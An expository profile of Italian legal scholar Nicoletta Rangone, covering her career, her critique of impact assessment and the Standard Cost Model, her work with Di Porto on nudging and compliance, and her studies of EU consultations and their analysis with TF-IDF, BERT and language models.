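# Nicoletta Rangone: career and research on better regulation, from compliance to artificial intelligence

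## Career, posts and early work on the quality of rules

Nicoletta Rangone is an Italian scholar of administrative law, which governs public authorities and their dealings with citizens and firms. She is a full professor at LUMSA University in Rome, where she studies how governments make rules and whether those rules work. Her field is better regulation, the policy of making rules through evidence, consultation and regular review. Both the European Union and the OECD pursue this policy. In a consultation, a rule-maker invites comments from those a proposed rule would affect. In an impact assessment, officials compare the likely effects of the available options, including doing nothing, before they adopt a rule.

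In her early work, Rangone examined what these tools can and cannot do. She later studied how people actually behave under rules, partly with the legal scholar Fabiana Di Porto, and then who takes part in consultations and the use of artificial intelligence in law-making.

### Training and university posts

Rangone took a PhD in public law at the University of Bologna, held a doctoral fellowship at the Université Libre de Bruxelles and qualified as a lawyer, according to the *Rome* page of the European Master in Law and Economics (EMLE), on which she teaches. Before entering academia, she worked for the Italian Competition Authority, according to LUMSA's *Chair holder* profile. She became an associate professor at the Politecnico di Milano and later a full professor at LUMSA, where she also directs the law school.

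Neither biography dates these steps, but she probably moved from the Politecnico to LUMSA between 2014 and 2016. She signed a 2012 article as associate professor at the Politecnico, and its repository lists her chapter *Behavioural Sciences in Practice* (2014), which suggests that she was still there around then. By September 2016 she was running an EU-funded course at LUMSA.

The publisher's flyer for Alemanno and Sibony's *Nudge and the Law* (2015), a collection to which she contributed, lists her affiliation as the University of Palermo. This looks like a mistake, since neither biography mentions a post there. My guess is that the publisher may have confused that university with LUMSA, which has students in Palermo as well as Rome. LUMSA later offered her course to the Palermo group by distance learning.

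### The Jean Monnet Module and Chair

Rangone held a Jean Monnet Module and a Jean Monnet Chair, both on the "EU approach to better regulation". These are three-year EU grants for university teaching about European integration. A Module pays for a short teaching programme, while a Chair goes to a named professor and pays for a fuller programme of courses and events. Rangone's Module ran from 1 September 2016 to 31 August 2019.

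LUMSA's profile of Rangone dates the Chair from 2019 to 2022, while EMLE gives only the 2019 start date, and LUMSA was still calling her a Jean Monnet Professor in November 2023. The grant probably ended and the title stayed in use. LUMSA's *Mission* statement for the Chair supports this reading, since it describes the experience of the funded years as passing into the university's ordinary courses.

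When LUMSA announced the Chair in November 2019, it promised a 40-hour master's course in English with a month's internship, a 20-hour advanced course, and a 30-hour summer school for professionals. The summer school built on executive courses that Rangone had organised in 2012, 2014 and 2015 with Marco D'Alberti of Sapienza University and Robert Baldwin of the London School of Economics. The programme also included a conference in October 2019 on the crisis of confidence in legislation, and workshops on topics such as informed consent and the role of psychology in regulation. By LUMSA's count, around 600 people studied under the Module and Chair together, and more than 100 of them were placed in internships.

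She has continued to teach the subject. In her 2025 course at LUMSA, a simulated impact assessment counted for 40 per cent of the marks for class exercises, and taking part in a real consultation counted for another 40 per cent.

### Advisory work and the seat on NUVIR

Rangone has worked on regulatory reform for the OECD and the World Bank. She has also done so for Italian institutions, including the authorities for competition, energy and corruption prevention, the ministries of justice and public administration, the Presidency of the Council of Ministers (the prime minister's office), and the regions of Lombardy and Lazio. Her biographies don't give dates or describe what she did for each.

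Rangone has a seat on NUVIR (*Nucleo di valutazione dell'impatto della regolamentazione*), the board that scrutinises the impact assessments of Italian ministries. The board began work on 1 January 2023, taking over from a group inside the unit that evaluates public investment. The prime minister appoints its five experts by decree for four years. LUMSA announced her appointment on 16 November 2023 in *Prof. Nicoletta Rangone, expert for the Italian Impact Assessment Scrutiny Board*, but did not give the date she joined.

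The government describes the procedure in its annual report to Parliament (Camera dei deputati, *Relazione sullo stato di applicazione dell'analisi di impatto della regolamentazione*, 2025). A ministry sends its assessment to the legal department of the prime minister's office. NUVIR then comments on each part, from the account of the problem to the consultation, and judges the whole "adequate", "adequate with observations" or "not adequate". If the first verdict is not simply "adequate", the legal department asks the ministry to revise the assessment, and NUVIR reviews it again. In 2024 the government capped the number of reviews at two because later rounds had brought only marginal improvements. Emergency decrees follow a simpler procedure with no overall verdict.

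Rangone very probably still sits on the board. EMLE's *Visits to Nuvir and AGCOM* names her among three members who lectured to visiting students, but the notice has no date. A four-year term that began in 2023 would run until at least the end of 2026.

### How a rule passes through the tools

In better regulation, a rule has a life-cycle of proposal, drafting, consultation, impact assessment, enforcement and review. Governments therefore try to improve new rules and to remove unnecessary ones from the regulatory stock, meaning all the rules in force in a field or a country.

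*The Quality of Regulation. The Myth and Reality of Good Regulation Tools* (Rangone, 2012) gives the example of eye diseases, which many workers develop when they use computers for more than a certain number of hours a day. Officials first define the problem, the step Rangone thinks most determines an assessment's quality. They then set an objective, such as a given fall in the disease by a given date, and measure the baseline, which is what will happen if the government does nothing. Rangone values the baseline partly because it helps officials resist pressure to legislate when nobody can show what is wrong with the present situation.

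She takes the example no further, but the remaining steps can be filled in. The ministry might compare a legal limit on screen hours with an information campaign or a code that employers write for themselves. It consults employers, workers and doctors, estimates the costs and benefits of each workable option, and chooses one if it can show that the benefits outweigh the costs. Lawyers draft the text in plain language. Once the rule is in force, inspectors monitor compliance, and some years later an evaluation checks whether eye disease has become less common. If it has not, the ministry amends or repeals the rule.

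Suppose the rule also obliges employers to report eye tests to an inspectorate three times a year. The Standard Cost Model, a method that began in the Netherlands, puts a price on paperwork of this kind:

yearly burden = (hourly cost × hours per report) × (number of firms × reports per year)

In an invented example, if 10,000 firms each file three reports a year, and each report takes two hours at €30 an hour, the reports cost €1.8 million a year. Cutting them to one a year would save €1.2 million, and officials can then ask whether the other two are worth that much.

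Governments also have blunter tools for dealing with existing rules. One is the "guillotine", which Italy introduced for state legislation in 2005. Officials list the rules, remove those that nobody needs, and simplify and codify the rest. Another is the sunset clause, an expiry date written into the rule itself.

### What the tools achieve and where they fail

Rangone's early argument appeared in *La qualità delle regole* ("The quality of rules", 2011), a book she wrote with Maria De Benedetto and Mario Martelli, a NUVIR member. The 2012 article is a revised version of her own contribution, so its argument is hers. De Benedetto wrote separately, in *Good Regulation*, about how the organisation and procedures of public bodies affect the quality of rules, starting from the problem of enforcement.

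Rangone considers regulation good when it is necessary, proportionate to its aim, consistent, well written and accessible to the people who must follow it. She argues that bad regulation is common because regulators seldom consider, or even know, what their rules cost, and turn to new rules as the easy answer to problems. Complexity also benefits consultants, who sell help with the formalities, and established firms, which welcome obstacles to newcomers. She puts most of the blame on the growth of government and on the many rule-making bodies that do not coordinate with one another.

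No tool can solve that last problem, so she gives the tools a limited role. They help regulators ask the right questions, but politicians make the decision. A minister may still adopt a rule whose costs exceed its benefits, for instance to pursue a fundamental goal of the state, but must justify the choice. In her account, the main practical gain is that officials see evidence before they decide and must give reasons that others can check, and that the people affected can take part in the procedure. Such participation matters most in civil law countries such as Italy, where it had been rare and informal.

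She argues from this that, in law, the quality of regulation is a public interest in its own right, separate from the interest in health or competition that a particular rule serves. An authority that accepts this must use the appropriate tools, bring in economists and social scientists alongside its lawyers, and explain its choices more fully. Her evidence is the spread of the tools across many countries, which is not conclusive because a government may adopt impact assessment to cut costs for business, or because the OECD recommends it, without recognising any new public interest. By her own account, Italy provided for impact assessment in law but largely treated it as a formality.

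Rangone criticises the Standard Cost Model for measuring only the cost of paperwork and ignoring both the other costs of compliance and the benefits of the rule. A simplification based on it can therefore remove protections along with forms. She also objects that the model assumes every firm complies fully and works at normal efficiency. Where firms pay an intermediary to do the paperwork, the intermediary may keep the savings. She thinks the method spread because it is simple and cheap and produces a sum of money that politicians can announce. In 2007 EU leaders set a target of cutting administrative burdens by at least a quarter by 2012.

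Experts can also manipulate impact assessments to steer a decision. Benefits often arrive later than costs and are harder to express in money, so analysts may underestimate them. Each assessment covers a single rule and captures little of how rules interact. Rangone proposes describing in words the benefits that are hard to value in money, planning reforms on an agenda of a year or more, and reserving full analysis for major rules. An assessment typically takes eight to twelve weeks, so requiring one for every rule would slow rule-making and produce superficial work.

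Italy began experimenting with impact assessment in 1999 and made it binding on the government in 2008. Rangone found that ministries mostly used it as a ritual to justify decisions they had already taken. She blamed two features of the procedure. Minor rules needed an assessment while major ones could avoid it, and ministries had to carry out economic analysis only for the option they already preferred, which defeated the purpose of comparing options. In many reports, ministries also confused policy options with types of legal act. They considered whether to use a decree or a regulation, and concluded that there was no alternative to legislation when Italy had to implement an EU directive. The department in charge had never used its power to keep a proposal off the cabinet's agenda.

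The article surveys official documents and scholarship but does not count how many Italian assessments were empty. Later figures support her at least on timing and quality. In 2024, leaving aside emergency decrees, NUVIR found only 35 of 105 first versions adequate. Senato della Repubblica's *Relazione al Parlamento sullo stato di applicazione dell'analisi di impatto della regolamentazione* (2025) reports that only 42 per cent of bills reached Parliament with their impact documents attached, and that the missing documents followed about 29 days later on average. The Senate document also records that ministries revised 59 of the 70 deficient assessments, and that almost none remained "not adequate" afterwards. NUVIR helps to write the government's annual report, so the verdicts on quality come from the body on which Rangone sits. An "adequate" verdict certifies only that an assessment has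 the minimum contents.

She has since taken her criticism of Italian law-making to a wider readership, arguing in an essay for The Regulatory Review that Italy's COVID-19 measures ran into the same legislative and regulatory problems as its ordinary laws.

In 2012 Rangone identified another weakness, which became a research subject of its own. Cost-benefit analysis and the Standard Cost Model both assume that people behave rationally, which she doubted, drawing on the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People put things off, neglect probabilities and respond to what is vivid. For example, a lamp that glows red when a household uses a lot of energy cut consumption more than text messages did. She proposed that officials treat a cognitive bias as a risk with a probability, and regulate against it only where the risk justifies a rule. The article contains no method for estimating that probability,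 but it gives examples of rules designed around how people decide. A default rule settles what happens to people who make no choice, so a government that wants more people in a retirement plan can make enrolment the default. Disclosure rules can show consumers the consequences of their financial decisions instead of giving them more information about the product.

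## Nudging, empowerment and why people comply with rules

Rangone developed her doubts about rational behaviour with Fabiana Di Porto, first in the 2013 article *Cognitive-Based Regulation* and then in *Behavioural Sciences in Practice*, their chapter in the 2015 collection *Nudge and the Law*. "Cognitive-based regulation" is their name for rules designed using evidence of how people actually decide.

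Rangone and Di Porto planned the chapter together but divided the writing, according to its first footnote. Rangone wrote the parts on the rule-making process and on nudging and its drawbacks. Di Porto wrote the parts on empowerment and its drawbacks, the replies to general objections, and the advice on choosing between tools.

### When behaviour matters to a rule

Di Porto and Rangone use the term "unresponsive behaviours" for what others call "irrationality". The term refers to behaviour that differs from what regulators expected when using a traditional tool, such as a ban, a tax or a duty to disclose information. Its causes include biases (systematic errors of judgement), mental shortcuts, emotions, culture and the people around us. These are all part of normal behaviour, so an investor who gives up on a long prospectus is not irrational, but has reacted in a way the regulator failed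 to expect. Di Porto and Rangone add that even regulators who know about biases will struggle to predict reactions, because several mechanisms act at once and not everyone has the same biases.

They reserve behavioural study for rules with a "behavioural element", because it takes time and money. A single experiment can last six to twelve months, as Rangone noted in *Making Law Effective*, her 2018 article on compliance. Some rules have a behavioural element because they exist to change what individuals do, such as how they recycle, travel or use energy. Others have a different aim that people's reactions could defeat, as when investors don't take in the information a disclosure rule provides. The element must also be important enough, because of the number of people involved or the harm they may suffer.

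Di Porto and Rangone argue that a bias alone does not justify a rule. Most minors, for example, are prone to conformism, which encourages them to start smoking. A regulator should not intervene just because minors conform, but if it has decided to reduce smoking among the young, it should take conformism into account when it designs the rule. They disagree with the American legal scholars Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes, who treat such biases as a new kind of market failure that can justify regulation by itself.

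Rangone seems less strict in her 2018 article, where she cites, without objection, European Commission guidance that intervention may be justified when biased behaviour causes a problem. The two positions are compatible only if officials have first identified some harm apart from the bias itself.

### How each stage of rule-making would change

Rangone illustrates consultation with a newly opened energy market in which few households change supplier. The example can illustrate the other stages too.

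Officials would first ask whether the existing rules failed because of how people make decisions. They would then study households' habits and divide the households into groups to find out which groups did not respond. The objective, perhaps more competition, would not change, since Rangone leaves the choice of goals to regulators. The options would include nudging and empowerment alongside the traditional tools.

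In the consultation, officials would question households as well as suppliers. They would ask whether people know how much energy they use, and whether they have ever changed provider in another market and saved money. If the answers left the cause unclear, officials could run a randomised controlled trial, exposing one group to the proposed measure and comparing it with a group that carried on as before. Such a trial tests one measure at a time, so it cannot fully replace an impact assessment of all the options. As Rangone had proposed in 2012, the assessment would treat each bias as a risk, and officials would regulate only if that risk exceeded a minimum threshold.

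Finally, the regulator would publish its reasons, along with the type of experiment, the sample and any decision to depart from the results. Some years later, it would check whether the rule had been justified and fairly balanced with individual freedom.

Rangone does not explain how to set the threshold, which is the hardest part of the scheme. She leaves regulators to decide which risks are unacceptable, so two authorities with the same evidence could reach opposite conclusions.

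### Nudging and empowerment

Unlike many writers, who call any gentle form of steering a nudge, Di Porto and Rangone use the word only for rules that steer people by exploiting a bias or an emotional response, often without disclosing it. Empowerment helps people overcome a bias and decide deliberately. Neither relies on financial incentives, and both leave people formally free to choose.

In 2009 experimenters in a Stockholm metro station turned a staircase into a piano keyboard that played as people stepped on it. A rule requiring builders to make stairs attractive in this way would be a nudge, because it would draw people to the stairs without asking them to think about their health. Hospitals in the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna displayed a poster reading "Stairs. Music for your health". Di Porto and Rangone class this as empowerment, since people have to read the message and make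 an effort to overcome their laziness. They report no results for either example, so the comparison does not show which works better. The staircase is also an odd example of a nudge, because nudges often work without being disclosed and this one was obvious.

Their energy bill is a better example. The company Opower compared a household in Pasadena, California, with about 100 nearby homes of similar size. Over the summer of 2010 the household used 2,450 kilowatt-hours of electricity, while its "efficient neighbours", the best fifth of the group, used 2,269. Opower therefore wrote on the bill that the household had used "8% MORE". The figure for all neighbours was 4,296, so Opower could have used the same data to congratulate the household on using 43 per cent less than its neighbours.

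For Rangone, only the comparison with neighbours makes this a nudge. The comparison uses one bias, conformism, to offset another, such as inertia. The choice of comparison matters because people who learn that they consume less than average may start to consume more. Regulators can prevent this "boomerang effect" by adding a sign of approval, such as a smiling face. They can cause a similar problem by complaining that many people evade tax, since readers may conclude that evasion is normal.

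Rangone also counts default rules as nudges. People stay with a default out of inertia and because they take it for a recommendation. Tobacco rules include two more examples. Plain packets remove the appeal of a brand, and pictures of disease exploit fear.

Di Porto's examples of empowerment include refrigerator labels that give running costs in euros, switching forms that the old supplier fills in for the customer, and websites that compare offers. She also lists training that helps patients manage an illness, and cooling-off periods, during which a buyer can reconsider a purchase.

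The boundary between the two categories is not always clear. Di Porto treats the framing of information as empowerment, but Rangone later put it in a "grey area", because a doctor who describes a treatment by the chance of survival rather than death also influences the choice. Spending limits are even harder to classify. Di Porto lists an automatic cut-off for mobile phone users under empowerment, while Rangone calls a preset limit in online gambling a nudge. Even so, other scholars drew similar distinctions in 2016, when Cass Sunstein wrote about "educative nudges" and Till Grüne-Yanoff and Ralph Hertwig wrote about "boosts".

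### Can open consultation answer the charge of manipulation?

Critics' main objection to nudges is that they manipulate people. Di Porto accepts the risk but replies that officials can explain the expected effects of a default during consultation and justify their final decision. In the 2017 conference paper *Tools for effective law*, Rangone gives much the same answer and adds that people need a clear and easy way to opt out.

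This answer is weak for nudges that depend on going unnoticed. The philosopher Luc Bovens, whom they both cite, argues that nudges typically work better when people are unaware of them, and Di Porto concedes that wide awareness could hardly be their main characteristic. A nudge may stop working if a consultation makes everyone aware of it, but if only a few specialists read the consultation, the nudge remains effective and hidden from nearly everyone it affects.

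Rangone reports a version of this objection in a footnote. The legal scholar Anne van Aaken argues that a public debate on organ donation does not make the nudge visible to a person at the moment it takes effect. Van Aaken is right about this. Consultation helps the public hold a regulator to account, but it does little for someone who opens an energy bill years later and doesn't know why it mentions the neighbours. For defaults, van Aaken suggests asking people directly, for instance when they turn 18 or renew a passport. It is hard to see an equivalent for the energy bill, which works through social shame.

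Other critics say that nudges impose the state's idea of welfare on individuals. Rangone replies that all legislation involves some paternalism, and that nudges often serve goals already set by a higher law, such as an EU directive on energy efficiency. The British scholar Robert Baldwin objects that nudges burden sensible people for the benefit of careless ones. Rangone suggests different rules for groups with different biases, but regulators would need to find out who has which bias, which could be expensive and intrusive.

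### Cost, weak evidence and the order of tools

Cognitive-based rules can cost more to design than ordinary ones because regulators may have to run repeated experiments. Di Porto expects savings on enforcement in return, but says nobody has fully assessed the rules' effects.

Rangone points out that a default works like a command if opting out is slow or confusing. If opting out is easy, many people may leave, including some who would not benefit from leaving. Nudges can also conflict with each other. On cigarette packets, a shocking picture may lead smokers to deny that they could get the disease, and so weaken the effect of the plain packet.

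Di Porto also acknowledges the limits of empowerment. Financial education may make people overconfident. There is hardly any data on how many consumers use their right to withdraw from a purchase, and a cooling-off period gives them time to think but doesn't prompt them to. Combining tools can also backfire. If the government teaches people about organ donation while making it the default, they may think harder, consult their families and donate less than the government hoped.

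Rangone advises trying empowerment first where evidence suggests that people can overcome the bias, because it is more transparent than nudging and respects their autonomy. Nudging is a "last resort" if the bias persists. For sensitive matters such as health, safety or the environment, a ban or a binding standard may be better than either, since a failed nudge would leave the public unprotected. This order is sensible but slow. Each experiment takes six to twelve months, so a regulator that tested empowerment and then nudging could spend up to two years before choosing a rule.

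### How large are the effects?

The results that Rangone collected in 2017 vary widely. In a British trial with 140,000 taxpayers, 67.5 per cent of those who received a standard letter paid. The share rose to 72.5 per cent when the letter added that nine out of ten people in Britain pay on time, and to 83 per cent when it referred to the taxpayer's home town. But a similar appeal in Minnesota had no significant effect. In the UK, practices that learned they were prescribing more antibiotics than most of their peers cut their prescribing by an estimated 73,406 items in total. A comparable letter to American medical providers had no measurable effect on their prescribing.

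Larger reviews have since lowered expectations of nudges. In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared nudges in academic journals with 126 trials by two American "nudge units", teams that test such measures for governments. The average effect was 8.7 percentage points in the journals but only 1.4 in the units' trials. They attribute most of the gap to selective publication, since striking results are more likely to reach a journal. In the same year, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled over 200 studies and found a small to medium average effect. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the effect almost disappeared after they corrected for publication bias.

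Even when the average effect is low, some nudges may work well while many do nothing. The newer evidence therefore supports Di Porto and Rangone's insistence on testing each measure in its own market, but it weakens the argument that nudges are cheap. A year's work for a gain of one or two percentage points is worthwhile only if the rule affects very many people or costs almost nothing to run.

### Why people comply

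In her 2018 article, Rangone turned from nudges to compliance in general. She distinguishes formal effectiveness, where people obey the terms of a rule, from substantive effectiveness, where the rule achieves its purpose. For example, when a financial adviser obeys a rule by disclosing a conflict of interest, the client may take this as a sign of honesty and trust the advice more. Similarly, many systems try to prevent corruption by requiring two officials to work together, but experiments suggest that people can be more corrupt in pairs than alone.

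Traditional enforcement relies on deterrence, which assumes that people weigh what they would gain by breaking a rule against the penalty and the risk of being caught. Rangone still supports deterrence, because voluntary compliance would fade if people saw others break the law and go unpunished. But penalties can undermine people's existing motives to comply. In a study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, more parents collected their children late after a fine was introduced, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for.

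People are also more willing to comply when officials treat them fairly, give reasons and let them take part in decisions. Researchers call this "procedural justice", and Rangone cites work that ranks it as the most important driver in the long term. Cooperative authorities also help by offering guidance and simple procedures. Some people obey just because it is the law, or because they believe that others do. Biases affect compliance too, since people judge risks badly and tend to think they are more ethical than they are. Rangone expects officials to investigate these drivers case by case and offers no general formula for weighing them.

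She proposes a "cognitive-based impact assessment" for new rules. Before offering money to whistle-blowers, for instance, officials would ask whether employees already feel a moral duty to report corruption, and whether payment would weaken it. She also wants rules that are neither so detailed that people look for loopholes nor so open that officials can abuse their discretion.

Rangone's proposals for inspections come mainly from research on tax. Taxpayers who face an early check tend to overestimate the risk of another one, which researchers call the "echo effect". Others cheat more just after an audit because they believe that a second cannot follow so soon. This is the "bomb crater effect", named after First World War soldiers who sheltered in craters because they believed that no bomb would fall in the same place twice. Rangone therefore suggests inspecting new firms immediately and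 others when they do not expect it. In her 2017 paper, she preferred to begin with light contact, such as a phone call and an offer of guidance, and said that researchers still had to test how long the echo effect lasts and whether it exists outside tax.

The early check raises the same problem as a hidden nudge. It works by making firms believe that the state is watching them more closely than it is, and an authority that said so openly would spoil the effect. The check also carries a practical risk, as Rangone cites evidence that too many audits make taxpayers feel distrusted and reduce compliance.

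She also recommends publishing inspection results, as several countries do with hygiene grades for restaurants. Display should be compulsory at least until customers come to expect it, because otherwise too few businesses may take part. She also suggested that forms ask for a signature at the beginning to encourage honesty, citing a 2012 experiment. The journal that published it retracted the paper in 2021 after other researchers found signs of fabricated data.

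### Effective law

Rangone drew her standard of effective law from this work. By that standard, a good rule reaches its goal with the least burden and without unwanted effects. De Benedetto and Rangone (2019) gave the idea a legal basis in *La questione amministrativa dell'effettività*, arguing that administrative law contains an implicit principle that administration must be effective. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. They returned to the theme with Guido Corso in an introductory book, *Diritto amministrativo effettivo* ("Effective administrative law", 2022).

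Italy's pandemic rules fell well short of this standard, in Rangone's view. In her 2020 essay for The Regulatory Review, *Italy's Complex Legislative Framework Impairs its COVID-19 Response*, she counts nearly 300 pages of rules in the first 30 days of the emergency. One decree allowed people to meet only *congiunti* (relatives), a word that officials then extended to "stable affections". For three months, anyone who left home for a permitted activity had to complete a form that kept changing, and the authorities treated mistakes on it much like breaches of social distancing.

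Another decree suspended consumers' right to change telephone company. The government dropped the measure after the competition authority objected. Rangone argues that a light impact assessment and a commitment to later review would have prevented such rules. But she also says the law already required a light assessment for these decrees, so the requirement alone was not enough to prevent them.

In *Taking Trust in Government Seriously*, De Benedetto, Lupo and Rangone (2021) connect compliance with trust in public authorities. They argue that sanctions can substitute for trust but may also weaken it, so authorities should educate and advise before they punish. Their essay in The Regulatory Review also recommends combining advice with predictive analytics so that authorities can help people avoid violations.

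## Who is heard in EU consultations

Online consultation made it easier to comment on a proposed EU rule, but mostly for those who were already organised. Large companies and associations watch official websites and have staff to write replies, while citizens and small firms often don't know a consultation is open. Officials can also receive so many comments that they miss the useful information in them. In *Improving consultation to ensure the European Union's democratic legitimacy*, Rangone argues that both problems are partly psychological.

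The European Law Journal accepted this article in August 2022 and published it online that year, although some citations place it in volume 28 and date it 2024. Rangone therefore wrote it before the release of ChatGPT, and she gives AI only a sentence and a footnote.

### What the procedural requirements miss

The European Commission set minimum requirements for consultation in 2002 and later built them into its better regulation guidelines. Consultation must start early, with clear documents, and give people enough time and a real chance to influence the decision. Officials must also explain how they used the replies. The OECD considers the Commission's system world class, but several EU bodies that examined it around 2018 found that few individuals and non-business groups took part, that technical language kept out non-specialists, and that people could not tell whether their comments had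 changed anything.

The Commission responded in 2021 with plainer documents and a simpler procedure. Rangone objects that neither its review nor its new guidelines considered cognitive bias among participants or officials.

Her main example is the 2015 consultation on the EU's energy efficiency directive. One article of the directive required suppliers to inform customers about their energy use, so households stood to benefit. Yet individual citizens sent only 6 per cent of the responses. Rangone points to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Replying takes time now, while the benefit is distant and uncertain. Firms that expect a rule to cost them money also have a stronger motive to reply than the people it would help.

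The 6 per cent figure shows that few citizens replied, but not why. A household that might save only a few euros a year can reasonably leave replying to others without being biased. The reason matters because a simpler form may overcome inertia but will do little for people who have correctly judged that one more reply won't change the outcome. Rangone says experiments would have to confirm both the biases and her remedies, though here too she would reserve experiments for serious cases.

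### Biases among officials

Officials may look for comments that confirm what they already believe, and Rangone thinks more experienced officials are more likely to do this. Officials also become reluctant to abandon a draft once they have spent months on it or announced it in public. She therefore values early consultation as a way to empower officials, as well as a courtesy to participants.

Her evidence comes from the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments much as NUVIR reviews Italian ones. The board complained that evaluations rested on "selective readings of the evidence", that draft assessments left out participants' views, and that the options often centred on a political choice already made. Rangone calls this an example of possible bias, not yet proof of it. Her caution is justified because officials told to reach a particular result would produce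 the same flaws.

Review by an outside body helps, but the board examined only about 15 of the Commission's 70 evaluations a year and usually did not see the questionnaires. Rangone also suggests involving other departments, but warns that like-minded colleagues can reinforce each other's views.

Officials can reduce information overload from unhelpful comments by explaining at the start what is wrong with the present rules, which parts of the proposal can still change, and what lies outside their powers. They can also choose a method that suits the participants, such as a panel for experts or a seminar for citizens.

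She is less convincing when she proposes ranking authorities by how many consultations they hold, how many individuals and small firms take part, and how often comments change the final decision. Such a ranking might shame a passive authority into action, but it would also reward authorities for holding unnecessary consultations or putting minor mistakes into a draft to correct later.

### Making it easier to reply

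Most of Rangone's remedies for participants are also forms of empowerment. A single website for all consultations saves people from searching, and the "Have your say" portal already does this for the Commission's own proposals. She would add EU agencies' proposals to the portal and check whether having to register and set a password puts individuals off. She would also have the Commission advertise consultations on television, radio and social media, and encourage schools and universities to discuss them.

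She wants a separate questionnaire for each group of people with similar profiles, so that small firms get a short one and citizens can describe their own experience. In the 2020 consultation on the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, all respondents, including citizens, were instead asked about the "gatekeeper role" of large online platform companies without being told which companies this meant. Wording can also bias the answers. More people oppose an estate tax when a question describes it as double taxation, so officials should use neutral terms or present the opposing argument as well.

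She also suggests nudges, such as telling a firm that comparable firms have already replied, or letting users "upvote" a well-argued comment. By this time she acknowledged growing doubts about how well nudges work, citing DellaVigna and Linos.

These measures are in tension with her advice on overload. If they succeed, officials will receive more comments, and personal stories take longer to analyse than ticked boxes. A study she cites found that business was less dominant in closed consultations, where officials choose whom to ask, than in those that combined open and targeted methods. An authority that wants to hear from households may therefore do better to invite a random sample of them, one of several options Rangone lists.

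### Sorting replies by computer

Officials summarise a large consultation by grouping the replies, and a bad grouping can make a minority view look like the majority's. Suppose the Commission proposes identity checks for sellers on online marketplaces. Among 20 small and medium companies, 11 small ones oppose the checks as too much paperwork, while nine medium ones support them because they lose sales to counterfeiters. Eight consumer associations also support the checks. If officials treat the companies as one group and report its majority view, the result looks like 20 against and eight in favour, when 11 respondents are actually against and 17 in favour.

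In *Mining EU consultations through AI* (2024), Di Porto, Fantozzi, Naldi and Rangone looked for mistakes of this kind in real consultations. They examined 830 responses on the proposals for the Artificial Intelligence Act, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. They compared the responses by vocabulary and by meaning, then checked the results against the Commission's own opinion groups. Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, who later built their own system for analysing consultations, identify the two techniques as TF-IDF and BERT in *Traceable by Design* (2026).

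TF-IDF gives each word in a response a weight. In its basic form, the calculation is:

weight = uses of the word in the response × log(all responses ÷ responses containing the word)

If all 100 responses contain "platform", the logarithm is zero and the word gets no weight, because it does not distinguish one response from another. If only ten contain "counterfeit" and one of them uses it three times, the word's weight in that response is 3 × log(10), or 3 in base-10 logarithms. Each response becomes a list of such weights, and a program can score how similar two lists are. The usual score runs from 0, when the responses share no weighted words, to 1, when they use the same words in the same proportions.

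This method would miss the link between "counterfeits" and "fake goods". BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, turns a passage into numbers that depend on how its words are used together. Passages with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers even if they have few words in common. A clustering program then groups the texts with the most similar numbers.

Di Porto, Fantozzi, Naldi and Rangone found low similarity among small and medium companies on all three proposals using both techniques, although the Commission had put these companies in one opinion group. They found the same for citizens and consumer associations in the consultation on the Digital Services Act. They conclude that computational tools reduce wrong groupings and so represent the different positions better. They think the Commission should use such tools consistently instead of occasionally, explain why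 it prefers one method to another, and write this into its Better Regulation Toolbox, the manual its officials follow.

The result for companies is fairly solid as a finding about texts, because two quite different techniques produced it, but it is weaker as a finding about opinions. "We support identity checks for sellers" and "We oppose identity checks for sellers" use almost the same words and are close in subject, while two firms may support the same rule for unrelated reasons. Low similarity therefore gives officials a good reason to reread a group's replies before reporting a common position, but it does not prove that the group's members disagree. All three proposals concerned digital technology, so the pattern may differ in farming or transport. The four researchers leave a settled method of grouping to further work.

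Di Porto had reached a related result in an earlier study without Rangone, described in her 2022 essay for The Regulatory Review, *Analyzing Language to Identify Stakeholders*. She and her co-authors used replies about the two platform laws to distinguish three groups: individuals and micro-organisations, small organisations, and medium and large organisations. The groups differed in how they used and understood terms such as "gatekeepers", which appears in the question that Rangone criticised. The earlier study supports separating small firms from medium ones, but it is not independent confirmation because it covers two of the same three laws.

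The Commission is revising its better regulation framework, which gives it an opportunity to adopt a common method. But *Safeguarding democratic lawmaking* (2026), the response from EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, warns that the reform could reduce transparency and limit participation.

### What AI could lose

Rangone sees AI first as a way to handle an overload of comments. In 2022 she wrote that it could help officials organise and analyse them. She developed the point in a 2023 article on AI and law-making and again in *Risks Without Rights* (2025), where she and the administrative lawyer Luca Megale expect AI to help officials assess every position in a consultation with many participants.

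Besides saving time, AI could put citizens' words into the technical language that officials use. Di Porto notes in The Regulatory Review that citizens' stories seldom influence a rule because they do not fit the language of decision-makers, and this kind of translation might help. But it can also change their meaning, and citizens who never see the technical version cannot correct it.

Rangone worries most that software may discard comments before an official reads them. Her 2022 footnote gives the example of a system that ignores documents with spelling mistakes. Such a filter would rarely affect a trade association, but it could exclude people with little education or those writing in a second language. Software may also merge distinct views, and participants who understand how it works may game it. In the part on consultation that she wrote for *AI for regulation and the (EU) regulation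 of AI* (Rangone and Megale 2024), Rangone therefore warns that AI may discriminate between participants and weaken the guarantees of participation.

Mass campaigns are the hardest case. If software treats 10,000 identical letters as one comment, officials can't see how many people cared enough to send them, but counting every letter means the campaign's organiser can outweigh everyone else. Under the Commission's toolbox, officials should analyse campaigns separately. This seems the best approach, but the European Court of Auditors found that they did not always follow it.

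### A system that quotes the replies

Bertaglia and colleagues call the 2024 study the closest earlier work to their own. They object that it groups whole documents and gives no way to trace a claim back to the passage that supports it. Their system links every topic it finds to a quotation from the response.

They tested it on the Commission's call for evidence on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law, which drew 4,325 responses between July and October 2025. The system splits attached documents into paragraphs and treats each comment typed into the web form as a single passage. A small OpenAI language model, gpt-5-nano, reads the passages one at a time. It assigns topics from a list of seven or proposes a new one, and must quote the words that justify its choice. From 4,322 usable responses, it produced 15,368 topic labels and 20,951 quotations.

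About 11 per cent of the labels fell outside the seven expected topics. They included age verification, digital ownership and censorship by payment companies, which a fixed list would have missed. The model generated 1,458 different new labels, many of them near-duplicates, and the researchers reduced these to 224 using software and manual review.

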